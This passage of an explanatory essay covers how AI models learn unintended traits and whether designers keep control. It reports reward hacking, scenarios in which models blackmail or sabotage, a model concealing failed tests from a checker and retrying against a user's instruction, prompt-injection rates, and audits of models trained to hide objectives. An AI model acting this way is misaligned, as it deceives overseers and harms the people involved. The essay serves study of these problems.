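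Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a form of further training that adds a small set of weights to a model and adjusts only those. The preference hardly transferred when there were too few or too many added weights, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended on the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. One student normally mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about animals. After training on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, the share rose to 50.4 per cent with the same standing instructions as in training, but only to 12.9 per cent with none.

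Their title may claim too much, though. Cloud's team had also found the effect in OpenAI models trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service adjusts the weights. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the central claim, although Ministral, one of the models it tested, showed essentially no effect.

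The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after it trained on a skilled teacher's unrelated output. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing the training text often failed to stop students from picking up the teacher's trait, but a modified training method reduced the transfer and kept most of the intended learning.

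This matters because developers now train models on a great deal of text written by other models, such as the K2 Team's roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The danger is probably greatest when teacher and student are closely related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the signal carried over less well between different models. It also found that researchers could partly predict which traits would pass on from how easily they could produce each one by adjusting the teacher's internal activity.

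### When a model learns to cheat

Learning the wrong objective can have side effects. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack in the kind of reward-based training the company uses also became misaligned in other ways.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated this finding in a simpler, openly available training environment, with four or five training runs in each condition. Models that learned to hack the reward showed more misalignment on separate tests. When the researchers closed the loophole, misalignment fell.

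It also fell when they left the loophole open but used inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions allow the shortcut or even call for it, so taking it is no longer disobedient. Like Betley's control with educational code, this suggests that a model learns from the apparent reason for an action as well as from the action.

Inoculation is only partly effective. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which it reduced emergent misalignment from about 20 to about 3 per cent, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study, in a different setting, in which inoculation made two of six models more willing to comply with explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour.

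Very little bad data may be enough to teach a model to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) set models mathematical tasks and checked separately whether a model passed the tests and whether its mathematics was right. The models learned to cheat when 1 per cent of the examples in an early stage of training showed cheating. The cheating returned and grew stronger in later training with rewards, and it spread beyond the original tasks.

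Side effects have also reached products. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that training data on business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and that this became known only after the model's release. Anthropic dropped that part of the training for the next version. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the dropped part had also covered robustness against adversarial agents.

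Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model became considerably more honest. But in one test of computer use without extra safeguards, attackers who hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded on the first attempt 7.14 per cent of the time, compared with 0.46 per cent for Opus 4.7. A commentary, *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, gives missing training as the likely reason. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 in a similar test with web browsers, but the attacks had been designed against Opus 4.7. The teachers could correct the fault once they knew about it, but the correction might weaken something else they had wanted to teach.

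### How often the lesson takes hold

These experiments can give a misleading impression of ordinary training, because researchers designed most of them to make something go wrong. Current models do what their makers and users ask most of the time, including in situations that were not in their training data.

Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.8 gives some idea of how rarely a model departs from what it was taught. The company monitored most of its internal use of the model and found attempts to get around a restriction on internet access in less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it checked. In some other cases the model kept retrying a failed request even though the user had told it not to, because it judged that stopping would waste good work. Anthropic also tested how well the model followed the company's written principles, and the model matched or beat the best earlier Claude model on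 all 15 dimensions.

Anthropic found that in about 0.1 per cent of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that differed from the purpose of the task. That would be several hundred of the several hundred thousand episodes sampled. In one instance outside training, the model planned to fill its record with clean output so that an automatic checker would no longer detect the failed tests. Anthropic found no general increase in bad behaviour alongside this speculation.

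Anthropic assessed its own work, largely with its own models, and could count only the misbehaviour that its methods detected. Another Claude model, which Anthropic had asked to review the assessment, pointed out that none of the tests was designed specifically to detect behaviour aimed at gaming the training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable. The results are therefore good evidence that models usually learn what their makers intend, but they are a rather weak basis for trusting models where a rare failure would be disastrous.

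### Teaching the reasons

Developers have recently tried to help models apply what they are taught to new situations by writing down the principles behind the lessons. The main example is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, which describes the character and values the company wants its general-purpose models to have. In the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says that explaining its reasons should make the model more likely to develop good values, but that the model's outputs may not always match the document.

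Anthropic researchers have published tests of this idea. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used three invented situations in which an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Without further training, Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 per cent of trials on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material:

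| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

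Every example in the second row showed the right action, yet most of the misbehaviour remained. Examples that included reasons worked much better. The advice worked equally well with a small fraction of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

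Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, because narrow or unrelated training had a side effect that the trainers wanted.

A good result on one of these tests can be misleading. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials. But Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on situations much like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models such as Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider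 training on the test risky, because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

OpenAI has a related method called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Anthropic compared a version of it with its own approach, which first teaches a model the content of a written specification and then trains it on conversations that follow the specification. The comparison used two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic's approach reduced misbehaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other, while its version of deliberative alignment reduced it to 48 and 14 per cent. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and based it on only one stage of OpenAI's method, so it was not a fair test of one company's method against the other's. Both approaches rely on written rules,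 and both reduced misbehaviour.

### Why words carry more than rewards

Turing's limit on what a teacher can convey through rewards explains part of the advantage, since a sentence can hold far more information than a yes or no. The kind of information matters too. In the original CoinRun training, an agent that fetched coins and an agent that went right would have earned the same points, so someone who thought the two goals equally likely at the start would have no reason to change that estimate after a million successful levels. Levels with the coin elsewhere can distinguish the two goals, and so can the sentence "Fetch the coin, wherever it is", if the pupil understands it.

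The same reasoning applies to blackmail. A model that has only seen examples of an AI declining to blackmail engineers could have learned to care about people, or merely to be careful in stories about engineers. Explaining that blackmail wrongs its victim makes the first lesson more likely, and the explanation clearly applies to sabotage too. This may be why, in Kutasov and colleagues' tests, examples that included reasons improved behaviour so much more than examples of correct actions alone.

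A CoinRun agent could not have used the sentence, because it had learned only from the game. A language model can use it because pre-training has connected "coin" and "fetch" with a great many other words. The teacher's explanation therefore depends on text that the teacher mostly did not write or read. Anthropic accepts this to some extent, writing in its constitution that it expects Claude to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text went into Claude's training.

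A model can also understand a principle without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise the constitution without adopting its values. *Shallow Beliefs*, for example, tried to prevent the side effects of reward hacking with synthetic documents instead of inoculation prompts. Behavioural tests suggested that the documents had implanted the intended belief, but the model still became misaligned.

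### Predicting side effects before training

If trainers could predict the unintended effects of training, they would regain much of the foresight they supposedly lose by teaching machines instead of programming them. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) sets out the research task of estimating unintended behaviour from a model and its training data before training begins.

To build a large collection of practice cases, Ye and colleagues used a program to search for small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers, about 150 in each, that would produce one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Of 9,119 candidate sets, 6,575 raised the rate of the intended behaviour in a small model. One set consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised. When the researchers trained five other models on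 each set, 72 per cent of the sets affected all five. Many of these effects therefore come from the data and not just from one model.

They then asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of the sets. The 21 who passed an attention check each examined eight sets, chose from the list of eight behaviours, and were right 63 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because many sets produced several behaviours and any of these counted as correct. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right 86 per cent of the time.

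The model's lead is less impressive than it looks, because most of its correct answers other than the behaviour that the program had searched for were "resisting shutdown". About 67 per cent of the sets produced that behaviour, so a person who always gave that answer would have beaten the researchers without reading any data. But the model also did better when only the behaviour that the program had searched for counted as correct. It named that behaviour in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for the researchers and 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

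A trainer may also be able to predict the effects of training from the model itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow training and could use it to predict how aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. But they already knew which questions to ask, and a developer worried about an unknown side effect would not know that.

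If such predictions become reliable, they would weaken the case that teaching gives up control. They would have to be recorded before training, concern the data that companies actually use, and cover serious behaviours that nobody had already listed. The case would be weaker still if trainers could use the predictions to remove a side effect without losing what they wanted to teach, which Anthropic may not have managed with Opus 4.8.

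If varied examples and well-explained principles continue to produce harmful surprises, that would weaken the case that the teacher keeps control, especially if larger models are more prone to them, as Schreiber and Goldstein found for insecure code. How common such surprises are in ordinary training is unknown. Ye and colleagues' collection cannot show how common they are, because their program searched for side effects and kept only the data that had them.

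## Cases in which designers could not explain what their system did

People who worry about taught machines point not only to experiments but also to cases in which designers wanted a useful system, often got one, and then could not explain what it did. For each case, it helps to know what happened, what nobody could explain, whether anyone explained it later, and whether the designers lost any control because they had no explanation.

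Accounts of these cases often conflate three things that can occur independently. A result is unexplained if nobody can say why the system produced it, and unforeseen if the designers did not predict it. It is uncontrolled if they cannot reliably get what they want from the system or correct it before it does harm.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that would give a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for another. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how he got one without designing it. He used a chip that software can rewire and confined the circuit to 100 components, called cells, in one corner. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and which neighbours it took its input from.

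Thompson's computer began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between them. It kept the best string and bred 49 others by splicing high scorers and changing a few bits at random. After about 4,100 rounds the output looked perfect. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project. The method differs from neural network training, but in both an automatic procedure changes numbers to raise a score, and nobody chooses the result.

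At first, circuits that merely passed the input through scored well enough for the search to get stuck on them, so Thompson adjusted the scoring formula to give them zero. The score didn't depend on which tone produced the high voltage, and partway through the run the best circuit switched from one arrangement to the other. Thompson was happy to allow either, since a problem with more solutions is easier to solve, as Turing had also thought.

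People were puzzled that the circuit could work at all. It had no clock, and each cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, while the slower tone repeats only every thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long. Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that 32 did. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

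The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10 degrees Celsius recorded in the laboratory during the run. When Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the windows on a breezy evening, the output became unsteady for one of the tones. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent, although another 100 rounds of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson had got the behaviour he scored for, under the conditions in which he scored it. As a remedy, he proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, each at a different temperature, much as the CoinRun researchers varied the position of the coin.

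Researchers later explained much of the circuit by probing it, simulating it and rebuilding it from separate parts. The unconnected cells lie beside paths that carry timing-critical signals, and disturbing the cells changes the delays. The circuit responds to the length of each pulse in the tone and settles on the right output within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends. The researchers never found out how it does this, because they could detect no activity in the circuit during the pulse. Their best guess was that some unidentified part of the chip slowly gained or lost charge.

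Although the researchers did not know how the circuit measured time, they could still assess its long-term reliability. A circuit of this kind might run normally for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, which half-second tests would never reveal. But every pulse resets the whole circuit to a fixed logical state, so they judged such a failure highly unlikely.

### Programs that sort without a reason

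A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. To sort three numbers, for example, a network compares the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again. For 16 numbers, the best known network had 65 comparisons in 1962, and people reduced that to 63, then 62, and finally 60 in 1969. Some had thought 65 or 63 could not be beaten.

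*Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes how Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks on a parallel computer. He started them with the 32 comparisons that most of the best human designs share and let chance and selection determine the rest. The best network this produced had 65 comparisons. He then evolved the test lists too, scoring them by how many mistakes they exposed, so that the tests became harder as the networks improved. This produced a network with 61 comparisons, one more than the best human design.

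In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, Hillis said he could see every line of his evolved sorting programs but "couldn't explain how they worked". He meant he had no explanation for why that sequence of instructions should sort numbers perfectly. He suspected that this kind of understanding may be possible mainly for things that are simple or engineered by people.

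Anyone can still check that such a network is correct by testing it on every list of 0s and 1s. Suppose it leaves a 9 ahead of a 4, and we then change every number above 4 in the original list to 1 and every other number to 0. This never reverses the order of two numbers, so the network's output will have a 1 where the 9 was and a 0 where the 4 was, which is still wrong. A network that fails on any list therefore also fails on some list of 0s and 1s. With 16 inputs, there are only 65,536 (2¹⁶) such lists, compared with about 21 trillion possible orders of 16 different numbers.

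A network for 16 numbers that passes all 65,536 tests will sort any input correctly, even if nobody can explain how it works. Hillis therefore lost no control over sorting by lacking an explanation. An explanation might have helped if he had needed to adapt a network to 17 numbers, since he would not have known which comparisons to keep.

### The patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project did not use its most accurate models, which were neural networks.

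AUC, the measure used to compare the models, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On one data set, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the method behind the two-weight spam filter. Out of 100 such pairs, the networks would put about nine more in the right order. On another data set, their lead was about 0.02.

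The project also tried a system that learned rules people could read. It was less accurate than the networks, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent them home without that care.

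The researchers could explain the asthma rule, but they could not see what the networks had learned. They assumed it included the same pattern, since the less accurate rule system had found it. They also knew several ways to correct that pattern, such as training the networks without any asthma patients. But they worried that other patterns might need correcting too. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually good care, and a network might have learned to rate them as low risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

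Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on one of the old data sets, which had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate risk score for each fact and for a few pairs of facts, and a doctor can inspect every score as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. The graph for asthma showed the old mistake, a lower risk for patients with asthma. Other graphs showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

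In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said he believed the 1990s network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the readable rule system had not learned rules about them. If he is right, the researchers had good reason to fear unknown faults, and the rule system had exposed only one of several faults.

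Every model in the project learned from the same misleading records, so opacity did not cause the fault. The records showed who died after the usual care, while the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. Opacity only prevented the researchers from finding out how far the problem went. They kept control over what happened to patients, but had to give up some accuracy to do so. Some researchers would make that trade a general rule for such decisions.

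### The tanks nobody can find

A more famous story illustrates a similar point, but there is much less evidence for it. In it, an army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network does very well on test photographs and then fails in the field. Someone notices that the photographer took the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and the pictures without them on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

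People tell this story as fact, but they disagree about which army it was, which pictures were sunny and how the mistake was discovered. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions, found no original study behind them and concluded that it probably never happened. The story should not count as evidence of what networks do. The pneumonia models are an example of the same fault, as are the networks Ratti mentions that classify medical images by marks left in them by mistake. Even if the story were true, it would illustrate opacity poorly, because the failure has a complete and simple explanation.

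### A prediction without a reason

Deep Patient, built at Mount Sinai in New York, is the usual example of a medical system that made useful predictions its makers could not explain. Miotto, Li and colleagues (*Deep Patient*, 2016) trained it on the hospital records of about 700,000 people. They turned each person's record into a list with 41,072 possible entries, including diagnoses, drugs, test results and topics from doctors' notes. They blanked out some entries at random and trained a network to fill them in. Three layers of this training condensed each record to 500 numbers, and nobody decided what each number should represent.

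The team then trained a separate classifier for each of 78 diseases to estimate a patient's risk from the 500 numbers. They tested the classifiers on 76,214 other patients, using records up to the end of 2013 to predict new diagnoses in 2014. The predictions were clearly better than those based on the raw records, and schizophrenia was among the diseases the system predicted best.

The system's ability to predict schizophrenia surprised Joel Dudley, who led the project, because doctors find the disease notoriously hard to predict. Big Medium's *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* quotes an MIT Technology Review article in which Will Knight reported that Dudley still did not know how this was possible. Dudley told Scientific American that the system had done all this "without ever having talked to an expert", but a practising physician had gone through the list of diseases and removed those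 that the records could not predict.

Dudley's team knew the data, the training procedure and the objective, and could have recalculated any of the model's predictions, but they did not know which features of a person's record pointed to schizophrenia, or why. Brandt's report in *Deep Learning* that the team had no idea how such models work is therefore too strong.

The explanation may be ordinary. The system predicted when a diagnosis would appear in a record, not when an illness would begin. A doctor who already suspected schizophrenia in 2013 might have described the symptoms in a note or prescribed a drug before anyone entered the diagnosis in 2014. The system would then have been partly predicting what doctors were about to do, much as the pneumonia models had learned from what hospitals usually did. A clinic would want to rule this out, because a warning based on doctors' own suspicions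 would be of little use to them.

Dudley's team tested the system on past records, so they lost no control over any patient's treatment. But without explanations, doctors would find it hard to know when to trust the system's predictions. Knight thought a tool like this should ideally give them the reasons for its predictions.

### Two machines in March 2016

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo, made by Google's laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was one that hardly any professional would have considered, and some commentators took it for a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and later won the match four games to one.

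DeepMind had not foreseen the move, but could explain part of it. One of AlphaGo's networks, trained to imitate human players, put the chance of a person choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. The program chose it because its search and its estimates of who was winning favoured it. Nobody could give a short account of why those estimates were right. But the team wanted a program that won at Go, and the move succeeded by that standard, as the unforeseen moves of Samuel's program had.

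In the fourth game, Lee played an equally unlikely move of his own. AlphaGo replied badly, and its estimate of its chances of winning stayed high for several moves before falling. Its makers could not correct the failure in time and AlphaGo lost, although only a game was at stake. The unpredictability that led to this failure had also produced AlphaGo's most admired move. Researchers later found that even weak strategies could beat some very strong Go programs.

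DeepMind researchers have tested how much players can learn by studying a machine's strange moves afterwards. They used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess and other games by playing against itself, without human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for patterns linked to its choice of one line of play over another. They kept the patterns that a second network could learn from examples and that did not already appear in human games. Four grandmasters then tried chess positions that illustrated these patterns, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and did better on new positions of the same kind.

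The experiment involved only four grandmasters, and practice may account for some of their improvement. They also learned from moves, without a written explanation of the idea behind them. But the experiment suggests that people can sometimes recover useful knowledge that nobody taught the machine.

Less than two weeks after the second Go game, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that was modelled on a teenage girl and learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexual messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. In *How can we control intelligent systems no one fully understands*, Dhar took this as a sign that learning machines are very difficult to control in complex environments, and quoted Wiener's warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine.

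Microsoft's chatbot Tay supports Dhar's concern about control, but it is a poor example of a system that no one understands. Many users deliberately fed it offensive material, and some told it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft explained within days that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not for this attack. A similar chatbot from the company, XiaoIce, had talked with millions of people in China without comparable trouble. Microsoft failed to foresee how people on Twitter would behave, and understanding every weight in Tay would not have helped it predict this.

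### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff started to check for verbal tics. One researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and asked them to include the word. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase did not seem alarming, and the habit persisted.

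When GPT-5.4 mentioned these creatures even more often, the company investigated again. At the time, ChatGPT offered users a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality could explain some of the difference, so the researchers also examined the training. They compared outputs for the same task with and without goblins or gremlins. In 76.2 per cent of the data sets, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with these creatures, which OpenAI had not intended.

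It was still unclear why goblins also turned up in answers outside the Nerdy setting. The researchers tracked answers with and without the setting through training and found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in both. OpenAI's likely explanation is a feedback loop. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contained goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. The company then used some of its models' outputs as examples in later training, which strengthened the habit. The examples for GPT-5.5 included many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a suspicious number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

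In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which showed the habit although it never offered the Nerdy personality. For its coding tool Codex, the company resorted to a written instruction. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins" and allows them only where they are clearly relevant.

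OpenAI's evidence is good but not conclusive. A stronger test would be to train the same model again without the reward and see whether the goblins disappear, but the company reports no such experiment. OpenAI also explained how the habit arose in training, as the K2 Team did with its looping models, but not how the model's weights produce it. Knowing the origin was enough for the company to identify which reward to remove.

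The goblins did no harm, but they show how long it can take to correct even a conspicuous habit. OpenAI could count the word automatically, but still needed several months and more than one new model to find the cause. Harmful traits can be much harder to count. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and no list of words would have reliably detected flattery.

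### Unexplained, unforeseen and uncontrolled

The cases look quite different from one another once these three descriptions are kept apart:

| Case | Did the designers have an explanation? | Did they foresee the behaviour? | Did they lose control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | In part, after later analysis | No | Only outside the conditions in which it evolved |
| Hillis's sorting networks | No | Yes, where they tested every case | No |
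| Pneumonia networks | No | They suspected one fault because of another model | No, because they did not use the networks |
| Deep Patient | No | No | No, in a test on past records |
| AlphaGo's move 37 | In part | No | No |
| Tay | Yes, within days | No | Yes, until they withdrew it |
| OpenAI's goblins | Yes, after several months | No | To a small extent, over several models |

None of these systems was unexplained, unforeseen and seriously out of control at the same time. The goblins came closest for a few months, but they were little more than a nuisance. The pneumonia networks might well have been all three if hospitals had used them to decide which patients to send home.

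The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, ran on code that a programmer had written by hand, yet its designers could not explain the first overdoses it gave patients. Programmed systems, like taught ones, can therefore behave in ways their designers cannot explain.

Seven famous cases cannot show how often people lose control of machines they don't understand, because people remember the cases that make good stories, and faults that nobody notices go unreported. They are more useful for showing when a missing explanation matters. Hillis could do without one because 65,536 tests covered everything that could go wrong. The pneumonia researchers had far too many combinations of symptoms and histories to test, and they could not safely find the networks' mistakes by trying the networks on patients.

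## Whether looking inside can recover control

The pneumonia researchers gave up their most accurate models because they could not read what the networks had learned. If people could read a network, they might not have to choose between accuracy and control. Interpretability research tries to explain a learned system's outputs by examining its internal workings. Amodei made the hopeful case for it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. His company, Anthropic, does a lot of this research.

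Amodei argues that many of AI's risks come from its opacity, which makes harmful behaviour hard to predict or rule out. Watching a model from outside is least reliable for detecting deceit, and he compares doing so to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Opacity also keeps AI out of some useful work, because companies cannot set firm limits on a model's errors and the law requires an explanation for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments.

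His remedy is a scan, like a patient's MRI, that would very likely reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, correct it with further training and scan it again.

Amodei said he would bet strongly on such a scan within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set a nearer goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Research published up to July 2026, much of it by Anthropic staff, is still well short of that goal.

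### From activations to features

As a model processes text, each layer of the network computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. Weights stay the same from one message to the next, but activations depend on the message. In the spam filter, the two 0.5s were weights, and their sum of 1 for a message with both words was an activation.

Researchers can record every activation in a language model, but few activations mean anything on their own. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic examined single neurons, the units that produce activations, some represented one word or concept but the vast majority represented a jumble of them. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several neurons, which researchers call superposition.

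Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts to represent. It could use the activations (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for tax and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. The first neuron shows −0.5 for both tax and rain, so nobody can tell them apart from that neuron alone. But someone who knows the three patterns can compare the activations with each one by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For a text about tax, this gives 1 for tax and about −0.5 for cats and for rain. If a text is about all three, the patterns add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost, so the scheme works only when few concepts occur together.

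In a real model, nobody knows the patterns beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for them. It rewrites the recorded activations as a mixture of patterns from a long list, using only a few at a time, and then rebuilds the activations from that mixture. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here a stands for the recorded activations, â for the rebuilt ones, and each f for how strongly the mixture uses one pattern. The first part penalises lost information, and the second penalises the use of many patterns. People choose λ, which sets the balance between them. Researchers call the resulting patterns features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but even a small model may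 contain a billion concepts or more.

The autoencoder is also trained rather than programmed, and it can do well on its training objective without finding the features its makers want. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

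### Tracing an answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how one active feature leads to the next in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. A list of active features does not show these steps.

The researchers used a replacement model, which imitates Haiku but has 30 million features in place of many of its ordinary neurons. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the method. For a single prompt, they calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final answer. They drew the result as a graph, removed the weak links and grouped features with related meanings. The features never reproduce all of Haiku's activity, so the graph also contains a remainder that nobody can interpret.

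For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also has a direct path from the Dallas features to "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues had to test it on Haiku itself. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible label that the features contribute to the answer, because changing irrelevant features should not have produced California's capital.

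### How a model added 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum and ends in a feature for sums near 92. The other handles only the last digits, and in it a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths give the right answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

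When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had traced a different one. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do addition by a separate route. So the false account is no sign of deceit, but it means that people cannot find out how a model works simply by asking it.

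The same feature was also active in text with no obvious arithmetic, such as when Haiku predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. An engineer who altered this feature to correct an arithmetic error might therefore also introduce errors into some citations.

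These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### Searching for a planted fault

Researchers can measure how well inspection finds faults by planting a fault in a model and asking others to look for it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained it to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

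*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. Amodei says some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But the result does not show that teams succeeded because they looked inside the model, since the training data contained a great deal about the biases and searching it by meaning was effective.

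Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test. They made 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated them with one extra tool at a time. It finished with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

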